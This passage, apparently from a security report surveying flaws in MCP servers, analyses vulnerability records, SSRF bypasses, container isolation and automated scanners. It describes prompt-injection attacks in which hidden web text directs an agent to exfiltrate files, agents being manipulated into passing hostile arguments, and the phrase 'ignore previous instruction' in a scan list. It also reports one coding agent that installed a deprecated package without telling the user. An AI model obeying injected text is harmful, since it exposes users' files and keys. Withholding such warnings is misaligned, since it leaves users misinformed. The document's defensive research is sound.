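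The researchers set the folder to `..`, which turned out to be the build account's home folder. Smithery's system passed the contents of that folder to the build, which followed instructions the researchers had written. The first attempt sent out a list of the files, and the second sent out `.docker/config.json`, which contained an access token for the cloud provider Fly.io. The researchers couldn't request the whole disk, because the build account had to be able to read everything in the chosen folder.

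Smithery used the token to store packaged servers, but it also let its holder control machines. It gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and GitGuardian ran a harmless command as root on one of them. The researchers also recorded incoming traffic on a hosted server and saw a client's key for the Brave search service. They could have done the same on the other servers and collected keys from thousands of customers. They write that most MCP servers use long-lived keys like this one instead of OAuth, so a thief has more time to use a stolen key.

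GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the fix on June 15. There was no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

An attacker who can write files can also take control of a machine more directly, through startup files such as Ana's `.bashrc`. On a Mac, a file in the `LaunchAgents` folder can name a program to start whenever the user logs in. Beber made a link to a new file in that folder and had Claude write a configuration through it. At the next login the Mac opened Calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. A program started this way runs with the rights of the user who logs in. If the server runs as root, an attacker can also alter system files and take over the whole machine.

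An attacker who can write to files may not need to run code to gain access. MITRE gives the example of adding a new account to the end of a password file. Deleting files rarely gives an attacker control, but it can stop a program from working. Deleting a file that the login system needs can lock out legitimate users.

### Isolating the server

If the server runs in a container, the operating system enforces the limit. The container has its own file system, and the user chooses which folders to mount in it. If Ana mounts only `projects`, parent steps lead to other folders in the container. The link `key.txt` still points to `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`, but that file doesn't exist in the container. A startup file written elsewhere in the container never runs on her laptop.

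The documentation of another file server, published on Glama, makes the same argument for containers, that the server can't reach files the user didn't mount even if its own checks have a bug. Stacklok's *Filesystem MCP server guide* also recommends blocking the server's network access, since a file server needs none. This stops the server from sending files out, although the model could still pass their contents to a different tool. Mounting a folder as read-only also stops the server from changing or deleting the files in it.

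Ana's mounted files remain exposed. If she gives the server permission to write, an attacker could alter a script in `projects` that she later runs outside the container. MITRE rates the effectiveness of sandboxes as "Limited" because it varies by sandbox, and some only reduce the scope of an attack.

Smithery built its servers in containers, but it let the attacker use a setting to choose which folder to copy into them. The container could not protect a token that Smithery's own system had placed inside it. If the token had only allowed storing packaged servers, whoever stole it could not have used it to run commands on the 3,243 applications.

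## What vulnerability records count, and how long repairs take

Two studies examined public records of MCP vulnerabilities up to February 2026. Like the individual cases above, these records show which flaws researchers find and report most often, but not what share of MCP software has a flaw.

### From 119 records to 24

He and colleagues searched the CVE database for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. They removed duplicates and reserved or rejected entries, which left 108. Of these, 72 had nothing to do with AI, since "MCP" has other meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare. They also excluded eight records that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

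Two researchers reviewed 30 of the discarded records and judged the exclusions appropriate. But the final list omits two serious flaws that the paper cites. One is the MCP Inspector flaw (CVE-2025-49596), which Tenable (2025), the security company that found it, calls critical. The other (CVE-2025-6514) is in mcp-remote, a program that connects local clients to remote servers. The security company CloudSEK reports that this flaw scores 9.6 out of 10 for severity. These omissions seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that its filtering retained all known high-severity cases from public advisories.

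Shi and colleagues ran a similar search of the NVD at about the same time. They started with 116 records and kept 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers, whereas He and colleagues kept only 11 flaws in servers, plus 8 in clients and 5 in development kits. The two teams probably began with much the same records, so most of the difference between 35 and 11 must come from how they chose which ones to count.

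Shi and colleagues also searched the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers and found 18 more flaws in ordinary bug reports. This brought their total to 53 flaws in 45 servers. A search of NVD alone would have missed a third of these flaws.

| Type of flaw | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 (29%) | 27 (51%) |
| Path traversal | 5 (21%) | 9 (17%) |
| Code injection | 4 (17%), labelled "remote code execution" | 2 (4%) |
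| Unauthorised access | 2 (8%) | 6 (11%) |
| DNS rebinding | 2 (8%) | 4 (8%) |
| Server-side request forgery | No such category | 3 (6%) |
| SQL injection | No such category | 2 (4%) |
| Other | 4 (17%) | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **53** |

The first three rows make up two thirds of the smaller dataset, but they overlap, since command injection often leads to remote code execution. He and colleagues classed a Flowise flaw that let outsiders run commands as unauthorised access. Remote code execution could account for up to half of the dataset if the Flowise flaw and the seven command injections were counted by outcome and added to the four cases already labelled that way. Half is an upper limit because the Git flaw among the seven does not run code by itself.

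### Severity and dates

He and colleagues report that 14 of the 24 flaws are Critical and 7 are High, together 87.5%. They suggest that MCP flaws are severe because servers often have access to files and databases. The share may also be high because researchers entering a new field look for its worst flaws first.

Some of the ratings are doubtful. The two flaws in Anthropic's Git server discussed earlier are rated Critical, but the paper's own reference list scores them 8.1 and 7.1 (High) on the older CVSS scale and 6.4 and 6.3 (Medium) on the newer one. Using the newer scores for only these two flaws would lower the combined share to 79%.

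The dataset can't show whether flaws are becoming more common. For 20 of the 24 records, the sources gave only a year, and the software used by He and colleagues stored each of these dates as 1 January. This is why 14 flaws appear in January 2025, when MCP was about two months old. The researchers explain this, but then describe seven records from January 2026 as the next clear burst. Only four records have a more exact date, and three of those fall in September and December 2025, so at least six of the seven January 2026 records must also be year-only entries.

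Other counts are much larger. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a company blog post, reports that Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee, analysed 99 MCP-related CVEs published in 2025. The count by He and colleagues includes 17 records numbered for that year. For January and February 2026, CloudSEK reports over 30, compared with seven in the count by He and colleagues. Broader definitions of an MCP flaw probably explain much of the gap. Command injection was also Kjoelen's largest category, at about 60%, so its rank seems more reliable than any one percentage.

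He and colleagues maintain a version of their dataset that extends beyond the 24 records, and they periodically check for new entries by hand. Their published percentages describe only the February 2026 snapshot.

### What rarely gets a record

Neither study has a category for prompt injection, even though He and colleagues observe that discussion of MCP's security has centred on it. A CVE record usually ties a flaw to particular versions of a product, and ideally a later version fixes it. When a model follows a malicious instruction in a document, it is often unclear whose product is at fault, and no single patch will stop it from happening again. The organisations that rejected Dynatrace's reports on tool poisoning each said the responsibility lay elsewhere.

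Many records involve prompt injection but are classified by the defect it exploits. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), on a flaw in the Markdownify server, describes an attacker who crafts a prompt that makes the server send requests. The entry lists the weakness as CWE-918, server-side request forgery, so a count by type would not show that the attacker used an injected prompt. In 40 of the 53 cases that Shi and colleagues collected, the flaw takes effect when a client calls a tool, and a model has normally written the arguments for that call. An attacker could start many of these attacks with hostile text, but would not need to if they could reach the server directly.

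Missing authentication is also rarer in vulnerability records than on the internet. Shi and colleagues found six cases of unauthorised access, whereas Zhou and colleagues found no authentication on about 40% of live remote servers. If an operator puts ordinary server software online without a login, the mistake is specific to that installation and normally gets no CVE number.

Researchers' preference for popular software affects these records too. Shi and colleagues ranked servers by GitHub stars and took 100 from the top. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry, the median server had one star and 7,156 servers had none. Few people are likely to audit such servers. Three of the 24 records in the smaller dataset come from a single product, Anthropic's Git server, which a security company had studied closely. A product may have many records simply because it received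 more scrutiny than others.

### How long repairs take

Developers had repaired 41 of the 53 flaws when Shi and colleagues finished collecting data. The average time from the first public report to the repair was 37.3 days. Users often wait longer, because this figure excludes any period when only the developer knew of the flaw. For Anthropic's Git server, that period lasted about six months. The figure also excludes any delay between the developer changing the code and users being able to install the new version.

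The 12 unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped tracking them. This is not a repair time, because the flaws may be fixed later or never. Developers had responded to nine of the 12 reports without fixing the flaw and had not responded to the other three.

The paper describes the response as slow, which is fair for the unrepaired flaws. But the five-week average may be ordinary for small open-source projects, and a few very long delays could have raised it even if most fixes were quick. The repairs were also substantial, changing an average of 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files, although some of those lines may have been tests or unrelated edits.

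Four of the 41 repairs (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable. The true number may be higher, because a repair that looks sound can fail against an attack the researchers did not think of.

### Markdownify and server-side request forgery

Markdownify converts web pages, PDFs and other files into Markdown, a simple text format. Its `webpage-to-markdown` tool takes a web address, fetches the page and returns the text. Before the first repair, the tool checked only that the address was not empty.

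That allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach. Suppose Ana runs Markdownify on her laptop. A stranger on the internet cannot open an administration page on her laptop (`127.0.0.1`) or on her office's private network, where addresses often begin with `192.168`, but Markdownify can. If a malicious web page gets the model to request one of these addresses, Markdownify fetches the contents and passes them to the model. On a cloud server, an internal address may supply access keys. *Otto Support*, a post by the security-testing company Bishop Fox, warns that one mishandled address can give an attacker a foothold in a cloud account.

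The attacker still needs a second request to get the contents out of the model's context. Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) includes a demonstration page with a hidden paragraph that instructs the model to read a system file with another Markdownify tool, attach the contents to the attacker's web address and fetch that address, all without asking the user.

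The developer's repair accepted only ordinary web addresses and refused private IP addresses. Shi and colleagues note that a user soon commented on how minimal this check was. The *markdownify mcp Report*, by the people who later defeated the check, explains that it treated the name in the address as text and did not look up which machine the name referred to. The check also ignored redirects, which are replies from a website that send a visitor to another address.

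| Requested address | Result of the check | Where the request ends up |
|---|---|---|
| `http://127.0.0.1/` | Refused | Nowhere |
| `http://localhost/` | Allowed, because `localhost` is a name | 127.0.0.1 |
| A public site that redirects to `http://192.168.0.1/` | Allowed, because the first address is public | 192.168.0.1 |

The bypass received its own number, *CVE-2025-65512* (2025). The record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is dated 10 December 2025, more than six months after the record of the original flaw. One faulty check therefore has two database entries, so a count of entries includes Markdownify twice.

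Users would have struggled to find out whether their copy of Markdownify was safe. According to Snyk's advisory on the original flaw, the developer had changed the code but not yet published a new package, so anyone who installed Markdownify in the usual way still got the old version. OpenCVE's history shows that the record listed all versions as vulnerable until July 2026, and then only versions before 1.0.0. For the bypass, INCIBE lists versions up to 0.0.2 as affected, while Snyk lists no fixed version. The severity of the original flaw is also uncertain, since INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) scores it 7.4 (High) on the older CVSS scale and 6.9 (Medium) on the newer one.

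A sound check resembles the one for file paths, in that the program has to find the real destination first:

```
address = look_up(name in the requested URL)
if address is missing or private: refuse
connect to that address, without looking the name up again
if the reply is a redirect: repeat every step for the new URL
```

The third line protects against DNS rebinding.

Checks for private addresses can also miss some ways of writing them. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), the check in the server auth-fetch-mcp missed `127.0.0.1` when an attacker wrote it inside an address in the newer, longer IPv6 format, because the parser had converted the digits to `7f00:1`. In another server, mcp-fetch, the check did not remove the square brackets that surround IPv6 addresses in URLs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) explains that the server therefore treated the address as a name, looked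 it up, found nothing and reported the destination as safe. Refusing the request whenever the lookup failed would have stopped that attack.

Markdownify's developer had the same problem in another server, mcp-fetch-server. *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published by the threat-intelligence company OffSeq on December 2, 2026, describes an SSRF flaw in the server's address-validation functions. The flaw has a severity score of 9.2, and version 1.2.0 fixes it. OffSeq had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

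### The same flaw at Google, JPMorgan and public bodies

Large organisations make this mistake too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations fixed SSRF flaws that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

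Google's flaw was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases (CVE-2026-14540, rated 8.0). The program did not check the IP address it was about to contact and did not restrict redirects, so a specially written path could send its requests to internal systems. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding.

JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation. One accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any address the caller supplied. According to Mohiuddin, the bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched a caller's address, so the adaptation introduced the flaw. He rates the flaw as medium severity. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

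In May 2026, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five cases fit that prediction. However, a researcher who looks for one kind of flaw will mostly find that kind, and the number of cases means little without the number of servers he checked. His June 2026 proposal for an internet standards document, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), describes a tool for detecting recurring flaws automatically. Its claim that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements is overstated, since servers must, for example, validate all tool inputs.

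SSRF made up only 3 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues had found by February. The later cases could mean that more servers now fetch web addresses, or that more researchers are testing for this flaw.

### Servers that nobody maintains

Some flaws will never be repaired. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026), published in November 2026, reports on research by Glow Labs, part of a security company. The researchers read transcripts of developers' real sessions with AI coding agents. In one example, an agent set up a connection to GitHub with an old Anthropic server from an archived repository, although GitHub maintains its own server.

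In 98% of the sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the old package's name from its model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for that package. The researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98% does not measure how often agents do this. They saw the behavior with several coding tools and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

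The archived servers contain four high-severity flaws. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start a different program instead of the browser and run any command. The user may have approved only web browsing, but the coding tool treats the command as part of the same permission. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaw.

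The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. None of the four flaws has a CVE number, so counts of CVE records omit them, and security tools that rely on those numbers will not flag them. The tools may not detect the server at all, because an agent can start it with `npx` without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. Developers and automated systems have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

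Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, thinks the makers of coding tools could block abandoned servers or warn users, but every maker would have to do so. Retraining models to forget the old names would be expensive. Only repairs by the packages' owners would protect people who keep using them, and the maintainers have ruled those out for the archived repository. But they said they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which would warn anyone who installs it. In one session, however, an agent received such a warning when it looked up a package, then installed the package without telling the user.

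## Scans of published server code

Many MCP servers are open source, so researchers can download thousands of them and apply the same test to each, whereas vulnerability records cover only the products that somebody chose to examine. Published scans put the share of servers with a security problem anywhere from under 1% to 86%. The scans check for different problems, and most report suspected flaws that nobody has tested.

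### Four methods and what each counts

Suppose a server has two tools, and `run_in_shell` passes a line of text to the shell:

```
def backup(name):
    run_in_shell("backup " + name)

def show_date():
    run_in_shell("date")
```

Only `backup` has a command injection flaw, since `show_date` always runs the same command.

Pattern matching searches for text or code structures that often accompany a flaw and reports each match as a finding. A simple rule that looks for `run_in_shell` would flag both tools. Rules for tool descriptions can be just as crude. AppSec Santa (2026) ran two scanners on 33 local servers with 433 tools, and the pattern rules produced 27 detections. Only six were real concerns, since the rules often flagged standard tool descriptions as threats.

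Taint analysis looks for paths through the code along which untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation without being checked. The researcher specifies which values are untrusted (sources), which operations are dangerous (sinks) and which checks make a value safe (sanitizers). Here `name` is a source and `run_in_shell` is a sink, so the analysis flags `backup` and ignores `show_date`. A finding can be a false alarm, for instance if the developer wrote a sound check that the analysis does not recognise.

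A language model can also read the code and list possible vulnerabilities. It may find problems that no rule covers, such as a permission check in the wrong place. Its findings are unverified, and models tend to report too many.

The last method is to start the server, send it hostile input and look for an effect, such as a new file on the disk. Because each finding is an attack that worked, there are few false alarms. However, the method misses flaws in servers that fail to start and flaws that the chosen inputs do not trigger.

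### How VIPER-MCP confirms a flaw

VIPER-MCP, the system that found the bytebot flaw, combines taint analysis with working exploits. Sun and colleagues searched GitHub for MCP-related terms and collected 47,647 public repositories. They removed clients, development kits, documentation and copies, and kept the 39,884 servers written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript.

The system first analyses the code with CodeQL, GitHub's program for querying source code like a database. It traces data from the arguments of MCP tools (the sources) to 367 kinds of operation that run commands, fetch web addresses or open files (the sinks). It raises an alert only if an argument can reach a sink without passing a check that the system recognises.

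An alert points to a place in a file, but an attacker who works through a model needs to know which tool to target. A second pass finds the smallest function that contains the start of the suspicious path and links it to a tool. The full system triggered a flaw in 120 of 130 servers known to have one, but in only 85 when the researchers removed the second pass.

The system then tests whether a request can lead an agent to the flawed code. It starts the server and attaches monitors that record what reaches the dangerous functions. A language model writes four requests in different styles, such as asking the agent to verify something or diagnose a fault. An agent connected to the server receives each request and chooses which tool to call.

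Another model gives every attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent chose the right tool and one for how far the hostile argument got. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the system reframes the request. If it chose the right tool but the argument failed, the system keeps the framing and changes the argument. The system carries the best attempt into the next round.

This can take several rounds, as it did with the server context-sync. Its `git` tool places a file path inside double quotes in a shell command, so an attacker has to close the quotes before adding a command. In the first round, the agent called the right tool but supplied an ordinary path. By the third, the system had worked out the right characters, but the agent escaped them, which made them harmless. The system kept reframing the request until it presented the argument as exact text that the agent must not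 alter. The agent then passed the argument on intact, and the eighth round produced a visible effect.

Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the hostile value reached the dangerous function and the result was observable. They confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws this way, which had led to 67 CVE numbers by the time they wrote. Of the 66 entries in their list of numbered flaws, 34 are command injection, 23 are path traversal, 8 are server-side request forgery and 1 combines the last two.

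### Why 106 is a lower bound

The result is fewer than three flaws per thousand repositories. The true number must be higher, because the system checks only for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. It does not check for SQL injection, in which input changes a database query, or for missing authentication. It also skips servers written in other languages, which the researchers estimate make up about 16% of the ecosystem, and tools whose purpose is to run commands.

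The total also excludes flaws that were already public. The researchers separately collected 63 servers with such flaws from vulnerability databases to test their system. Servers that depend on an outside service may not have started during the scan.

The method also assumes that the attacker can reach the server only through the agent. In the context-sync case, the agent kept tidying up the arguments, which blocked the attack for several rounds and may have blocked every attempt on other servers. An attacker who can send requests directly to a remote server doesn't face that obstacle.

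Results also depend on the choice of model. In a separate test, 25 pairings of smaller models each triggered vulnerabilities in between 0 and 88 of 130 servers. The counts were lowest when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write the attacks, because it usually refused.

Sun and colleagues report that their system missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers, or 7.7%. But the system had discovered 67 of those servers itself. The researchers attribute the misses to flaw types that the system does not model, so all ten are probably among the other 63 servers, which would make the miss rate for that group 16%. Both rates cover only servers that the researchers had managed to run.

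They gave two other scanners the same 130 vulnerable servers and 130 servers in which two experts had found no flaw of these kinds:

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Other servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner, which probes running servers | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner, which judges descriptions and settings | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |

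The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had already found half of the vulnerable servers. Some of the flags counted as wrong may point to real problems outside the three types. Still, a scanner that reads only descriptions cannot detect a flaw in the code, such as the one in bytebot.

The low rate per repository also depends on which repositories the researchers counted. The 39,884 from their broad search of GitHub include experiments that hardly anyone uses, and servers that can't have any of the three flaws because they never run commands, open files or fetch URLs.

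### Scanners with fixed rules

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, report on 1,899 open-source servers. Their abstract states that 7.2% of servers contain general vulnerabilities and that 5.5% exhibit tool poisoning. The 7.2% is 42 of the 583 repositories that the researchers scanned with SonarQube, a widely used program that checks code against a set of rules, although the abstract's wording suggests that both percentages are shares of 1,899.

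The second figure, 5.5%, comes from a much smaller sample. The researchers drew 83 repositories at random from the 583 and installed each server by hand to run a specialised scanner, mcp-scan. The scanner worked on 73 servers and flagged four. With so few servers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. A flag also indicates only potential tool poisoning and does not prove that a developer planted hostile instructions.

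Of the 42 repositories that SonarQube flagged, half exposed credentials, such as an OpenAI key written into the code. Anyone who finds such a key can use it at the owner's expense. The study's eight categories don't include command injection or path traversal, the two most common flaws in the collection that Shi and colleagues made from public reports, so the 7.2% figure provides little information about those flaws.

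Some of the findings also have little to do with MCP. The five projects with more than five findings each had all added MCP to a larger existing product, and 85% of their findings were in deployment files, which describe how to install and run software. SonarQube found nothing in the servers that the study classed as official.

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *MCP-in-SoS*. They found at least one weakness in 191 (86.0%) of the 222 Python servers they examined, all of which had more than 100 GitHub stars. They used CodeQL and a similar program, Joern, for which they drafted 54 queries with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also ran Cisco's scanner on some repositories. Together the tools produced 15,962 findings of 51 types.

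The count of 191 includes every repository with at least one finding of any type. The tools flagged missing authorization in 154 repositories, missing authentication in 129 and path traversal in 82. Some of the missing checks may be harmless, because a local server such as Ana's needs no login and the code doesn't always show how somebody will run a server.

The researchers tested their Joern queries for valid syntax and stable behaviour but do not give a false-alarm rate. They say they sent project owners working exploits, but not how many of the 15,962 findings they confirmed this way. The 86% is therefore the share of popular Python servers on which these tools raised at least one alarm.

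Kumar and colleagues also place about two thirds of the flagged repositories in the "High" or "Very High" risk bands. Their score for a repository combines a typical risk value *R* for its weaknesses with its number of findings *N*:

```
score = R × log10(N + 1)
```

The logarithm keeps repositories with thousands of findings from dominating. The researchers then take another logarithm and rescale the scores so that the lowest repository gets 0 and the highest gets 100, with each band covering 20 points. A repository's band therefore depends on the others in the sample, so even a collection of fairly safe servers would have one in the top band. The risk values come from MITRE's general catalogues, which do not describe what an attacker could do with a particular server.

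### Registry entries

Registries list MCP servers so that users can find and install them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) gathered 67,057 entries from six registries in the summer of 2025. There were fewer distinct servers than entries, because some entries led to the same repository and others led to none. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which also covered six marketplaces, analysed 8,060 valid servers and described the markets as inflated by low-value entries.

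Li and Gao scanned code from only four registries, and only for servers from which their program could extract tools. Judging by the rates they give, this covered 31,058 of the 67,057 entries. They ran Semgrep, a rule-based scanner, and then checked whether each flagged line belonged to a tool. They flagged 833 entries, or 2.7%, with rates ranging from 1.2% on MCP Store to 4.4% on mcp.so.

The researchers read the code of 41 flagged servers from mcp.so and judged four to be false alarms. They counted a finding as real if a tool passed an argument directly to a dangerous operation without any check. For example, one server that creates charts passed the model's text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The researchers did not run exploits. If the other registries had a similar share of false alarms, about 2.4% of entries had a real flaw by this standard.

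That is roughly nine times the rate from VIPER-MCP. The rules covered more kinds of flaw, and a finding did not have to remain exploitable after an agent rewrote suspicious arguments. A defective server listed in several registries can also be counted once for each listing.

The same scan searched tool descriptions for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" or attention-seeking labels. It found 18 suspicious servers, most of them demonstrations that researchers or teachers had made vulnerable on purpose. Obvious tool poisoning therefore seems to have been rare in public registries in 2025. The search would have missed attacks in subtler language and descriptions that changed after the scan.

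Li and Gao also found a way to attack users without changing a server's code. Most registry entries link to a GitHub account and repository. When a developer deletes an account, GitHub lets someone else register the name after 90 days. An attacker could register the name, create a repository with the old title and put a malicious server in it, and the registry would still list it. Li and Gao found 212 entries that had dead links and account names available to register.

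Renamed accounts carry a similar risk. GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one, but the redirect ends if somebody registers the old name and recreates the repository. Attackers could take over 304 entries this way. Together the two groups make up about 1% of the 52,539 entries in the four registries that link to outside code. The researchers did not report that anyone had taken over any of these entries.

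Developers can publish example configurations for their servers on mcp.so. Among 5,659 examples, the researchers found nine that contained a GitHub access token, and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. An attacker could have used a working token to alter its owner's repositories. When the researchers checked again later, they found only one token, which had expired.

### Language models as reviewers

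Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, had language models review more than 19,000 open-source server repositories. The authors work for TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. They narrowed the findings in stages:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini lists possible vulnerabilities | 17,558 |
| Gemini reviews its own list and removes errors | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
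| Claude Haiku 4.5 reviews the sample | 438 |
| The researchers check those 438 by hand | 93 |

The researchers judged 4.1% of the sampled findings to be exploitable. Gemini removed few of its own errors. Claude, using a new prompt, rejected four fifths of the sample, but only about one in five of the findings it kept was real.

Over half of the 438 reports did not account for context. For example, the model sometimes reported that SQL injection would let a caller change a database that the server already let callers change. Another 17% concerned missing authentication, which the researchers had told the model to ignore. Of the 93 confirmed flaws, 26% were SQL injection, 22.5% were remote code execution, 19% were path traversal and 7.5% were authentication checks that a caller could bypass.

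From these results, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 4% of repositories, some 770, contain an exploitable flaw, with a range of 600 to 1,650. They multiply 4.1% by 19,000 repositories, but 4.1% is a share of findings. Applied to the roughly 15,000 findings they sampled from, it gives about 610 flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories, since some repositories had more than one. At that ratio, 610 flaws would affect about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total.

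This corrected figure could still be too low, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that Claude rejected, and some of them may have been real. The researchers allow for this in the upper end of their range by assuming that Claude may have missed up to 40% of the real flaws.

They also report that 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws showed signs of AI-generated code, compared with an estimate of at least 20% overall. The signs they looked for included emoji in the code and an unusual number of error-handling blocks. Large programs are more likely to have many such blocks and more likely to have a flaw somewhere, so the difference does not show that AI-written code is less safe.

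### Popularity and verification badges

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* combines the findings of that audit with data from GitHub and three other directories of MCP servers. It covers 9,695 servers. The audit flagged 5,832 of them, but for 3,573 the only issue was a lack of authentication. The researchers set those aside, which left 2,259 servers with 4,982 issues. Both 5,832 and 2,259 are cited as the number of servers with security issues, and both appear in the original.

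Missing authentication still accounts for 2,054 of those issues, because the researchers kept it in the count when a server also had another problem. The next largest groups are arbitrary file access (880), denial of service (490), command injection (476) and server-side request forgery (422). Another 101 are tools designed to run code.

TrendAI calls the issues in the 2,259 servers "confirmed", but they come from the automated audit, which people checked only in samples. Most of the audit's findings in the earlier sample proved invalid, so many of these may be invalid too. It is safest to say only that a language model found something worth investigating in 23% of the servers.

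The study's main conclusion is that a server's popularity does not predict its safety. The average number of issues per server was about the same for servers with no stars, a few stars or more than 50. Verified servers had nearly as many issues on average as unverified ones. Servers with no recorded commits (saved changes to the code) had the most, which the researchers attribute to flaws copied from other projects.

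These averages appear to cover only servers with at least one issue. If so, they show that flawed popular servers have about as many issues as flawed obscure ones, but not that popular servers are equally likely to be flawed. Popular servers also tend to do more, so a similar number of issues could mean fewer per feature. The practical advice is still sound, because TrendAI found tools that passed their input to `eval` in a server with more than 100 stars, and a flaw in a popular server exposes more people.

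### Comparing the figures

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Method | Confirmation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | New flaws of three types | 39,884 repositories | Taint analysis, then an agent | A working exploit for each | 106 (0.27 per 100) |
| Li and Gao | Entries with a flaw in a tool | 31,058 registry entries | Pattern rules | 41 read by hand, 37 upheld | 833 (2.7%) |
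| Li and Gao | Servers with suspicious descriptions | 31,058 registry entries | Word lists | Read by hand, mostly demonstrations | 18 (0.06%) |
| Hasan and colleagues | Repositories with a general vulnerability | 583 repositories | Fixed rules | No exploits reported | 42 (7.2%) |
| Hasan and colleagues | Servers with potential tool poisoning | 73 servers | Scan of descriptions | No exploits reported | 4 (5.5%) |
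| Oliveira and Fiser | Exploitable findings | 2,287 machine findings | Language models | 438 checked by hand | 93 (4.1%) |
| TrendAI | Servers with any issue | 9,695 servers | Language models | Samples checked by hand | 5,832 (60.2%) |
| TrendAI | Servers with more than missing authentication | 9,695 servers | Language models | Samples checked by hand | 2,259 (23.3%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Repositories with any weakness | 222 popular Python servers | Code queries, plus a scanner on some | No count of confirmed findings | 191 (86.0%) |
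| Kumar and colleagues | Repositories flagged for path traversal | 222 popular Python servers | Code queries, plus a scanner on some | No count of confirmed findings | 82 (36.9%) |
| AppSec Santa | Genuine concerns | 27 detections on 33 servers | Pattern rules | Author's review | 6 (22%) |

Reported flaw rates fall sharply when someone checks the alarms. After allowing for false alarms, the registry scan found flaws in about 2.4% of entries, and the 19,000-repository sweep found them in an estimated 2.3% of repositories. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the studies covered different kinds of flaw. Both are far below the 23% and 86% that come from mostly unchecked alarms.

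Kumar and colleagues sampled popular servers, which probably have more code for a tool to flag, while the largest scans included almost anything on GitHub. A rate of 2% or 3% may therefore not apply to a well-known server.

Articles about MCP also often say that 82% of servers use file operations prone to path traversal and that 43% have command injection flaws. As worded, the 82% figure counts servers by the operations they use. It would include Ana's file connector, which opens files that a model names, however carefully the connector checked each path. The number of servers with a faulty check must be smaller. TrendAI's 880 cases of arbitrary file access could affect at most 9.1% of its 9,695 servers, even if every case was real and on a different server.

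The 43% figure refers to a flaw, but the large scans do not support it as a rate for MCP servers in general. The same study found 476 command injection issues, which could affect at most 4.9% of the servers. The 43% might be accurate for a small group of servers chosen for testing. Readers can also easily mistake a share of flaws, such as command injection's share of vulnerability records, for a share of servers.

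## Tests of live servers for missing and faulty authentication

Source code rarely shows whether a server on the internet requires credentials, because one company may run a program behind a login while another runs the same program with no protection. To find out, researchers have to contact running servers and examine the replies.

A server with improper authentication may require no credential, accept one that an attacker can guess, or have a login that lets the wrong person in. Padilla found access tokens that were predictable or even empty. Langflow's automatic login was an extreme case of a faulty login, because it gave an administrator's token to any caller. Early fixes shortened the token's life, but versions up to 1.12.8 still issued one to any caller, according to *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026).

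### Finding servers and confirming them

MCP servers have no fixed port and no complete public list, so researchers first have to find them. Search engines such as Shodan and FOFA regularly contact machines on the internet and store the replies. Researchers search those replies for signs of MCP, such as a header called `mcp-session-id`, and look for hostnames that begin with `mcp`.

Cruz explains in *It’s 2 AM. Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, a report for the cyber-risk company Bitsight, why scanners need to narrow down their targets before testing them. Bitsight knows of hundreds of millions of web endpoints, too many to test quickly. Cruz tried three common paths on each promising endpoint (`/mcp`, `/sse` and the root, `/`), so the scan would have missed a server at an unusual path.

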